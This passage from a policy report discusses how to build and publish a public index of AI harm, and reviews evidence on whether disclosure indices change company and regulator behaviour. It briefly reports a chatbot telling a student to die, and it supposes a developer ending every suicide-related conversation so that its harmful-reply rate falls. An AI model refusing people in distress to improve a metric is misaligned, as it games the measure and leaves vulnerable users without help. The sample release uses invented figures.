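The terror alert failed partly because one signal had to serve both police chiefs and the public, so an AI index needs two products. The public should get a single page with a plain sentence and no more than about five sub-indices. The page should also give a combined figure if almost every reasonable set of weights shows it moving in the same direction. Specialists should get a dashboard with every indicator, broken down by sector and available to download.

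The index page needs to show the sub-indices because readers can't act on the combined figure alone. A reader who learns that harm is up by 9% still needs to know whether to worry about phone calls, cars or benefit letters.

### Bands without a dose-response study

Without dose-response studies, which for air pollution show how much illness follows from how much exposure, compilers have four options for setting thresholds:

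- **Past values.** The worst fifth of past quarters could count as "high". This is easy, but if harm grows steadily, nearly every new quarter will be "high".
- **Capacity.** The threshold could be the number of cases that fraud investigators or crisis counsellors can handle. Something real changes at that point, but a budget cut would lower the threshold without any change in harm.
- **A political decision.** A legislature or citizens' panel could decide how much harm is tolerable. That has democratic authority but may take years.
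- **Change.** The band could show whether harm is higher or lower than a year earlier, and whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

Bands based on change are the best choice for now, because compilers can calculate them from data they already have. However, a severe harm that stays equally severe would show "no clear change", so the count must appear beside the band. Words are better than colours for labelling the bands, since many readers would take green to mean safe. The table applies the rule to AI-enabled fraud.

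| Band | Rule | Advice to the public | Advice to officials and banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | The whole 95% interval for the change is above zero | If a relative asks for money, hang up and call a number you already have | Delay large first-time transfers and warn customers |
| No clear change | The interval includes zero | Keep the same habits | Keep current controls |
| Lower | The whole interval is below zero | Keep the same habits, because the risk remains | Find out which control worked before cutting any |
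| Not enough data | Too few cases, or a missing source | None from the index | Collect the missing data |

The rule will produce some false alarms. If none of five harms has changed, there is a 23% chance that at least one will be rated "higher" or "lower" by luck (1 − 0.95⁵). With 99% intervals the chance falls to 5%, but the index would miss more real changes. Every band should also expire when the next edition appears, so that a warning lapses unless new data support it.

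### Late reports and thin data

The 170-day average delay for news reports of self-driving incidents, which *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* measured, would distort a quarterly chart badly. Suppose that 100 incidents happen every quarter, and that delays follow an exponential distribution, in which short delays are common and long ones rare. The share of a quarter's incidents on record t days after the quarter ends is:

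```
share = 1 − e^(−t/170) × (1 − e^(−91/170)) / (91/170)
```

| Days since the quarter ended | 0 | 91 | 182 | 273 | 364 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents on record, out of 100 | 23 | 55 | 73 | 84 | 91 |

Because some reports arrive late, a chart drawn on the last day of a quarter would show harm falling from 91 to 23 over a year in which actual harm had not changed. Compilers could divide each count by the share of reports expected to have arrived so far, but this magnifies chance variation. A count of 23 would become an estimate of 100, with an interval of roughly 60 to 140.

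It is better to wait three months and then compare each quarter's count with the count for the same quarter a year earlier, as it stood after the same delay. This comparison still fails if reporting speeds up, so compilers should also publish the average reporting delay. Sources with short legal deadlines, such as crash reports, suit a quarterly index. News-based counts are better as annual context, and compilers can update survey figures once a year, showing the date of the latest survey beside them.

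Publishers should list every revision, with the old figure, the new one and the reason. IMD's clock page shows 18 minutes at the top, but its FAQ still explains a reading of 29, so a visitor could quote either figure.

If a sub-index is missing, compilers should publish no combined figure that quarter. Suppose three sub-indices stand at 130, 105 and 92, which average 109. If the source for the first fails and compilers average the other two, the headline figure drops to 98.5, turning a rise into a fall. Compilers should not record the gap as a zero either, because a zero implies that someone has made a judgement, as level 0 does on the nuclear scale.

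Small numbers also limit how local an index can be. If a region records about 100 cases a year, the count has to change by almost 30% from one year to the next before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A count of four wrongful arrests is compatible with an underlying rate of anywhere from about one to ten. Regional figures for fraud could appear once a year, and city figures make sense for driverless cars. For most other harms, a breakdown by sector is more useful, because a hospital manager needs to know about medical transcription errors wherever they occur. The terror alert also moved toward warnings for specific sectors. In August 2004 officials raised it only for financial firms in New York City, northern New Jersey and Washington, and the 2009 task force wanted more targeting of this kind.

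### How a blog post became a "study"

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a blog post published by the AI Incident Database on 2 February 2026, surveys 108 new records. Under the heading "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model", the text describes a repeated pattern in which a faked celebrity or politician endorses an investment and victims send money. It gives no rate and no estimate of how many people lost money. Judging by their titles, roughly a quarter of the 108 records concern fraud with faked faces or voices. Others concern a tax authority's chatbot that gave wrong guidance and a Waymo car that ran over a cat. The list dates 45 of the records to before November 2025, including one to February 2020.

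Four days later *The Guardian* ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". TechCentral.ie's *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026) repeated the label on 9 February. The figure then appeared in advertising. In *The era of ‘seeing is believing’ is over*, Tallant, chief executive of a company that sells remote contracting software, cited 108 new issues "from November 2025 to January 2026 alone", treating the dates when editors added the records as the dates of the events.

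Atherton had not called the post a study, and had written that some of the events were old. In May, Atherton described the records as a snapshot of press reports and classified 22 of the next 109 records, about a fifth, as synthetic-media scams and consumer fraud. The records therefore do not show that such fraud was growing as a share of the total.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* treats the episode as evidence that the public wants declarations about AI harm, and that whoever makes them has a duty to get them right. Part of that duty is to assume that any sentence will be quoted without its context. The word "now" in the heading implied a change that the post did not measure. A safer heading would have been "About a quarter of our new records are deepfake scams", followed by a sentence explaining that nobody knows whether such scams are increasing. Before each release,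 publishers could ask a few journalists to write a headline from a draft, then rewrite any passage that led to an inaccurate one.

Automated summaries need the same check. The title of OECD's *AI-Driven Scams Surge with Deepfakes and Realistic Impersonations in 2026* (2026) describes a surge in 2026, when the year was only one week old. According to the AI-generated summary below the title, experts only expect a surge.

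### Who should publish it

| Publisher | Independence | Access to data | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical office | Strong, though a government can replace its head | Good for surveys, but needs a law to obtain company data | Strong |
| Regulator | Weak, since the figure reflects on its own work | Best, through reporting duties | Strong, but priorities change with governments |
| International body | Exposed to pressure from member states | Depends on members | Usually strong |
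| University | Good if developers do not fund the work | Mostly public data | Often ends with a grant |
| Nonprofit | Depends on donors | Mostly public data | Varies widely |
| Insurers | Weak, because they sell cover against the harm | Claims data that others lack | Lasts while the market pays |

Governments have a poor record with warnings that affect their own popularity. *Report Recommends Simpler Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009) mentions past complaints that the terror alert system was a political tool. Statistical offices are safer publishers, but they also face political pressure. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a jobs report with large downward revisions. This is a reason to announce the index's revision schedule years ahead.

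The World Bank's business ranking shows how an international body can yield to pressure from its members. An index also needs a publisher that will endorse its results. The OECD has the reach to publish a global index, but its incident monitor carries a notice that the information does not represent the organisation's official views.

Outside government, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has maintained the Doomsday Clock for almost 80 years, whereas CSET stopped annotating AI incidents after two years. The MIT tracker relies on the AI Incident Database and would stall if the database did. Insurers can fund credible, independent research, as they do at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

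Ideally, a regulator would collect reports by law, a statistical office would compile and publish the index, and a university or nonprofit would check it independently. Without such a law, a university or nonprofit is the realistic publisher, and its index would be narrower.

### A sample release

The country and all the figures in this example are invented.

> **AI harm, April–June 2027**
>
> Published 30 September 2027. Next release: 30 December 2027.
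>
> **Complaints of AI-enabled fraud rose by about 30% in a year. Sexual deepfakes showed no clear change, and fewer people wrongly lost benefits.**
>
> Combined index: **109** (95% interval 102 to 116), where April–June 2026 = 100. The three harms with enough data have equal weight. The index also rose under 93% of the other weightings tested.
>
> | Harm | Apr–Jun 2026 | Apr–Jun 2027 | Change (95% interval) | Band |
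> |---|---|---|---|---|
> | Fraud complaints involving AI | 5,000 | 6,500 | +30% (+18% to +43%) | Higher |
> | Sexual deepfakes reported by victims | 390 | 410 | +5% (−9% to +21%) | No clear change |
> | Benefits wrongly stopped after an automated flag | 3,000 | 2,760 | −8% (−13% to −3%) | Lower |
> | Wrongful arrests after face recognition | 3 | 4 | Not calculated | Not enough data |
>
> **Advice until 30 December.** If a relative or your bank calls to ask for money, it is safer to hang up and call back on a number you already have. We recommend that banks delay large first-time transfers.
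>
> **Harm compared with use.** Agencies wrongly stopped 8 benefits per 1,000 flagged claims, down from 10. Nobody counts attempted frauds, so there is no rate for fraud.
>
> **Possible reporting effect.** More victims may be reporting fraud than last year. The annual victim survey in December will help to show whether they are.
>
> **Revisions.** Fraud complaints for January–March 2027 rose from 5,900 to 6,300 because banks forwarded 400 late cases. The index does not change, because it compares counts taken three months after each quarter.
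>
> **Major events.** There were no major events this quarter. The index does not measure the risk of a future disaster.

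## Whether public indices change what developers and regulators do

The advice in the sample release would reduce harm only if people and banks followed it. Publishing a figure can change behaviour in at least five ways, and each requires something different from the publisher.

| Route | Example | Must the figure name a company? |
|---|---|---|
| Users avoid the harm | A pensioner hangs up on a cloned voice | No, but it needs practical advice |
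| Buyers and investors punish | A hospital drops a transcription tool that invents symptoms | Yes |
| Companies protect their reputation | A developer fixes a fault before the next ranking | Yes |
| Regulators set priorities | A labour inspectorate visits more warehouses | No, but it needs a breakdown by sector |
| Journalists ask questions | A reporter asks a minister why fraud rose | No, though names make an easier story |

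Harm also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to publication. To show that publishing an index caused a change, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it, for instance by looking at places or companies the index left out.

### Air readings, which name no polluter

Southern California used to issue a smog alert whenever forecast ozone passed a fixed level. The air is almost the same on days just above and just below that level, so a difference in people's behaviour between them is probably due to the alert. Neidell (2009), in *Information, Avoidance Behavior, and Health*, used this method, called regression discontinuity, and found that alerts significantly reduced attendance at two large outdoor attractions, which is causal evidence for the first route.

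The effect of alerts wears off quickly. In data up to 1997, an alert on a single day cut attendance by 15% at the Los Angeles Zoo and by 8% at the Griffith Park Observatory. On a second consecutive day of alerts, the drops were 5% and zero, neither statistically significant, and on a third day the zoo's attendance did not fall. After one day without an alert, the response returned. If people tire of a warning within two days, a quarterly index that rates fraud "Higher" for a year will probably lose most of its readers' attention. Advice that changes with the fraudsters' methods might hold their attention longer.

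Neidell also estimated a significantly larger effect of ozone on asthma among children and elderly people after accounting for the alerts. Some people had stayed indoors, so hospital admissions alone made the air look less dangerous than it was. An AI harm index could mislead in the same way. If older people stop answering calls from unknown numbers, fraud complaints will fall even though fraudsters are just as active, and some older people will miss calls from their doctors.

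The US embassy in Beijing began posting hourly pollution readings on Twitter in 2008, and other American embassies followed. *US Embassy Air Quality Tweets Led to Global Health Benefits* (Jha and La Nauze, 2022) uses satellite data to compare pollution before and after the monitors were installed, and in places with and without them. The analysis covered 36 countries (University of Queensland, 2022). Jha and La Nauze estimate that the monitors reduced fine particles in the host countries by 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre, or roughly a quarter to a half of the current American annual limit of 9. They value the reduction in early deaths at $127 million a year for the median city.

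The monitors were not placed at random, so some other change in those cities could explain part of the fall. But the satellite data are independent of the embassies and local officials, and the monitors started in different years, which makes a coincidence less likely. The study is therefore fairly strong causal evidence.

The embassy readings are also the best precedent for an index of societal harm, because they did not identify individual polluters. The researchers suggest, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review, that daily readings may give governments the evidence they need to act on pollution. Google searches for terms such as "air quality" also rose after a nearby embassy began posting readings. Searches for face masks had also risen when China automated its own monitors, and Greenstone and colleagues note that such searches strongly predict purchases.

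The programme also shows how easily this kind of influence can end. Achanta and Aung (2025), in *Air quality indicators*, report that public access to the embassy data stopped in March 2025. The *Bulletin of the World Health Organization* had accepted their paper on pollution in Indian cities but withdrew the acceptance because nobody could check the raw data any more.

### Factories, mines, restaurants, surgeons and countries

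Most research on disclosure concerns publications that do name somebody. The US Toxics Release Inventory, created by a 1986 law, lists each large factory's releases of toxic chemicals. When the government published the first figures in 1989, the listed companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day, according to the economist James Hamilton. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose share prices had fallen most later cut their emissions more than their competitors did. This supports the investor route, because a fall in share prices on a single day has few other explanations.

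Advocates more often cite the fall in total reported releases, which dropped by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. This is much weaker evidence, because every factory above a certain size had to report, leaving no comparison group, and Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. Some of the fall was also an artefact of the reporting threshold. Lori Bennear estimated that up to 40% of the decline in Massachusetts could have come from plants that dropped below the quantity at which they had to report.

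Mine safety disclosure provides a cleaner test, and *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a precedent for AI. Since 2010, mine owners listed on US stock exchanges have had to include their safety records in their financial reports. Hans Christensen and colleagues compared their mines with those of unlisted owners, and found that safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13%. The records were already on the regulator's website, but the requirement put them in a document that investors and executives read. Where an AI index appears may therefore matter as much as what it contains.

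The most famous result in this literature did not hold up when re-examined. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the county with the rest of California and reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by 20%. For years policymakers treated this as proof that letter grades could save lives. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the result with better data. They found that a record salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced, so admissions were bound to fall afterwards. The original method also produced the same apparent effect in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

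An AI index will probably face the same problem, because legislatures tend to act after something terrible has happened. If a surge in voice-clone fraud leads to a new index and the fraud then falls on its own, the index will appear to have worked. Compilers can check whether fraud fell as much in a neighbouring country that published no such index.

Disclosure can also cause harm. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published death rates after heart bypass surgery. David Dranove and colleagues compared elderly heart patients there with those in other states, and concluded that surgeons had shifted towards healthier patients and that sicker patients ended up worse off. In a survey of Pennsylvania's heart surgeons, 63% said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill.

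Both states had adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were, so adjustment reduces this problem but does not remove it. An AI developer could respond in the same way by ending every conversation that mentions suicide. Its rate of harmful replies would fall to almost zero, and some people in distress would get no help. An index of harmful replies should therefore show the refusal rate next to the harmful reply rate.

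Country rankings can change laws. Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons argued in *The Power of Ranking* (2019) that the World Bank's *Doing Business* report led governments to reform their business regulations, and that some set up teams to improve their position. India campaigned to improve its ranking and rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition. The sequence of events is well documented, but the Bank ranked almost every country, leaving few unranked ones for comparison. The evidence that the rankings caused reforms therefore rests on timing, media coverage and officials' statements.

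Changing a law also does not necessarily change what happens in practice. Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the report's figures for how long permits took with the times firms reported, and found almost no relation. The same ranking also tempted officials to falsify the data. An index that can influence governments gives them reasons to make both real and cosmetic reforms, and its scores may not show which kind they made.

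### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the longest-running index of AI companies, scores how much developers disclose about the models that underlie products such as chatbots. It is a conduct index with 100 yes-or-no indicators. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, one of the index's creators hoped that comparing companies would motivate them to become more transparent. Scores have since risen and then fallen.

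| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that companies submitted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Company reports for 7, researchers' own searches for 6 |

The second edition has the best claim to have changed what developers do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and that several set up internal processes to prepare their reports. The companies wrote these reports because the researchers asked for them, so the link between the index and the disclosures is unusually direct, but there is no way to tell how much the earlier ranking contributed. Some of the information was also easy to give, such as a statement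 that a company had not used human labour to create training data.

The fall to 41 has several causes, which the average alone does not separate. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says that the researchers updated the indicators and made several of them stricter. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and all four scored poorly. The group averages that Wan and colleagues publish imply an average of about 49 for the other nine companies, so roughly half of the 17-point fall comes from the newcomers.

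Some of the rest of the decline comes from companies disclosing less. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training, but it no longer does. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports the two steepest falls in score, Meta's from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Without rescoring the 2024 reports by the 2025 rules, it is impossible to tell how much of either drop is due to the harder test.

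Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. If a public ranking made companies compete, the early leaders should have defended their places. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency. They observe that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the full ranking, and suggest that large developers want to avoid the bottom but gain little from being at the top.

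The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Corporate buyers can demand documents before signing a contract, unlike users of free chatbots. This fits the idea that indices influence developers through buyers, although these companies may also have fewer secrets to protect.

Compilers of a harm index need data on the use and impact of AI models to calculate denominators and misuse rates. In 2023 every company was opaque about its models' effects on society, and in 2025 data on use and impact were still among the least disclosed. Bad publicity from three editions has not led companies to release these data, so compilers will probably need a law requiring disclosure.

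### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has graded leading developers since November 2024. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the fourth edition, in which seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six domains. Each expert chose how to weight the evidence, and the published grade is the average of the experts' grades.

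In the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, Anthropic got the top grade, a C, and the other five companies got D+ or lower, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. By December 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic shared the top grade of C+, according to a *Los Angeles Times* article on Magzter. In July 2026 Anthropic still had a C+, but OpenAI had fallen to a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores as 2.66 and 2.28 out of 4.3.

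The best grade has risen by a third of a letter in 20 months, which is small enough that a change in the panel's opinions could explain it. Over the same period, the companies weakened some of the commitments that the panel was grading. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. These four took the top four places, so ranking highly did not stop companies from weakening their pledges.

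Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and the institute credits it with a more detailed safety framework. But the institute gives no evidence that Meta wrote the framework because of its grade. It also notes that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and the EU approached, which is a simpler explanation.

Better grades would not necessarily mean less harm, either. In "current harms", one of the six domains, the Future of Life Institute gave no grade higher than a B- and failed two companies. Those grades describe the companies' models and practices, not how many people were hurt.

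### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best evidence that publicity can change an AI product comes from a test of face analysis software. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii classified faces as male or female. They used photographs of members of parliament, roughly balanced by skin tone and gender. The products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

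Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, as *Gender Shades* in February 2018. In August 2018 Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test, adding Amazon and a small company, Kairos. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | In the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
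|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions within about six months of receiving the results. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced theirs. Companies rarely admit that an index influenced them, but Valley News quotes IBM Research's chief scientist, Ruchir Puri, as saying that he "responded pretty much right away".

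The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weak because nobody had tested them in 2017, so their gaps may also have shrunk over the same 15 months. The companies were also not randomly assigned to the two groups, and Kairos is a doubtful control because it had responded publicly to the first audit. The causal claim is strong for IBM and Microsoft, which explained what they did, but only suggestive for the difference between named and unnamed companies.

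IBM reported that its new version had an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but the auditors measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only the cases where its software was at least 99% confident, which shows why outsiders needed to repeat the test.

The improvement was also narrow. In October 2019, Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities (*Saving Face*, 2020). Microsoft and Amazon had by then been through public audits, but Clarifai had not. On guessing gender, the gap between groups was 0.25 points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai. On guessing age, which nobody had audited, Microsoft and Amazon had gaps of about 29 points.

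Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may give companies a reason to fix only the task that the public is watching. This is a mild form of Goodhart's law, since the companies fixed a real fault but left the next one alone. However, Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered, had a gap of only 11 points on age, so unaudited companies do not always do worse. All three products were least accurate at guessing age, which may partly explain the gaps.

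A more basic objection to what the audit achieved is that software can guess everyone's gender equally well and still misclassify transgender people and help the police watch a neighbourhood they already over-police. In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling such software to the police for a time. These decisions probably did more to reduce harm than any fall in error rates. They followed mass protests against police racism, and the audit was at most one of several causes.

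### What listed companies tell their investors

Companies listed in the US must describe in their filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be held liable for misleading statements. If AI incidents damaged companies as the investor route assumes, the incidents should appear in these filings, but they seldom do. Chincholikar and Chawla traced 307 AI incidents at 21 listed companies and could identify only four in the companies' filings.

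Allmendinger and colleagues asked the easier question of whether a company had mentioned the same *kind* of risk. They merged records from the three main incident databases into 9,001 incidents and compared them with 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, there were filings both before and after the event. A language model sorted incidents and filings into 24 types of risk, and its labels closely matched a human coder's on a sample of each.

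Two Alphabet incidents from November 2024 illustrate the comparison. In one, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet had already warned of that type of risk in its filings. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, and Alphabet did not mention that type of harm in its filing before the incident or the one after.

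In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company did not disclose the type of risk before or after the incident. That share varied greatly with who was harmed and how.

| Kind of incident | Type of risk never disclosed |
|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 33% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 42% |
| Harm to individuals or organisations | 41% |
| Harm to groups | 53% |
| Harm to society | 78% |
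| Disinformation, damage to the information ecosystem and concentration of power | 98% |

Chance does not explain the last row. Companies disclosed 1% of these harms in advance, compared with 29% when the researchers randomly reassigned the types of risk among each company's incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose harms in their filings when somebody can make them pay. People can sue over leaked data, for example, but not over a slightly worse-informed electorate.

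Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to rewrite its warning to mention the incident. The overall share of undisclosed risks still fell, from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies began to mention many types of risk around the same time, after ChatGPT's release, so a general change in awareness explains this decline better than pressure from any one incident or publication.

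The study counts a warning that AI "may produce inaccurate output" as disclosure of every chatbot error, so true coverage is lower than it reports. It also leaves out private companies, although OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Neither gap weakens the main conclusion for an index of societal harm. Investors are least likely to hear about the harms that such an index is meant to measure, and publishing a national total would not give them a reason to care.

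Some incidents led companies to change their products, each time after pressure from outsiders. Cruise recalled the software of all 950 of its driverless cars after a crash in October 2023. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million settlement, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. Allmendinger and colleagues credit regulators, courts and the press for these changes. A harm index could help such institutions decide where to look, but it does not replace them.

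### Regulators and legislators

Public evidence about AI has helped legislators decide what laws should require. Buolamwini (2019) cited both rounds of the face analysis audit in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Raji and colleagues found that several proposed laws, or the memos supporting them, treated such audits as a test that software should pass before use. They objected because a vendor could pass on the audited task and fail on others. Wan and colleagues say that the first edition of their index influenced the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act and a bill in Congress.

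Incident counts have a weaker record of changing behavior. Advocates of a federal database cited the rise in the OECD's figures, and a Senate bill's press release relied on coverage of the misread reports to NCMEC. Both numbers were poor guides to harm, and both were used to support proposals that already had backers. It is much harder to find a regulator that moved inspectors or changed its priorities because an incident count rose.

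One reason may be that officials cannot easily find their own subject in the databases. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, tried to look up harm to American workers, as an analyst in a labour ministry might. In August 2024 the AI Incident Database had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched 721 incidents for words such as "hiring" and "firing", read the results and found 57 relevant cases. "Compensation" matched 33 incidents, of which 11 concerned the effects of AI on workers.

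The OECD's monitor had a "workers" label, which returned 600 incidents over 19 months. However, the label also covered people who build AI systems, and 35% of its records were marked as future threats, compared with 25% across the monitor. Entertainment was prominent because Hollywood strikes get more coverage than warehouse injuries, so a labour inspector who relied on these counts might inspect film studios first.

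Compilers could fix part of this with little effort by labelling each record with the industry and occupation codes that official statistics already use. An inspectorate could then compare AI-related warehouse injuries with all warehouse injuries, although the bias towards newsworthy industries would remain.

### An index that names nobody

Nearly all the evidence that publicity changes AI companies concerns named companies. The transparency index and the safety index rank them, and *Gender Shades* influenced three firms that could see one another's results. A society-wide harm index doesn't name companies. If it reports that fraud complaints rose by 30%, every model developer, telephone company and bank can assume that the figure is about the others.

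The embassy readings show that a figure can work without naming who is responsible, but the host governments knew roughly where the pollution came from and could order a power station to clean up. Only some parts of a harm index have this advantage. A single agency usually decides whether a benefit claim is paid, so readers can tell which body is responsible for "benefits wrongly stopped after an automated flag". Injuries from driverless cars can be traced to a handful of operators. Figures for fraud, sexual deepfakes and false posts don't show who is responsible. The index is therefore more likely to change what happens with benefits and driverless cars, and publishers should name the authority responsible for each harm where there is one.

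Nobody has tested any of this, but a new index would be a good opportunity to do so. Publishers could release fraud figures for a randomly chosen half of a country's regions in the first year and for the other half a year later. If fraud in the two halves differed during the first year by more than chance would explain, the difference would be due to publication. The comparison would have to use bank losses or a victim survey rather than complaints, because people who read about fraud may become more likely to report it, and complaints would then rise even where publication was helping.

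Such a trial could detect only a fairly large effect. With 20 regions of about 100 cases a year, each half would have about 1,000 cases, and the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in fraud of roughly 13%. That is about the size of the fall in mining injuries, one of the better results for disclosure, and differences between the regions would make the test weaker. A country with more cases, or a trial over several years, could detect a smaller effect. The trial would also have to be planned before the first edition, because a figure can't be withheld once it has been published.
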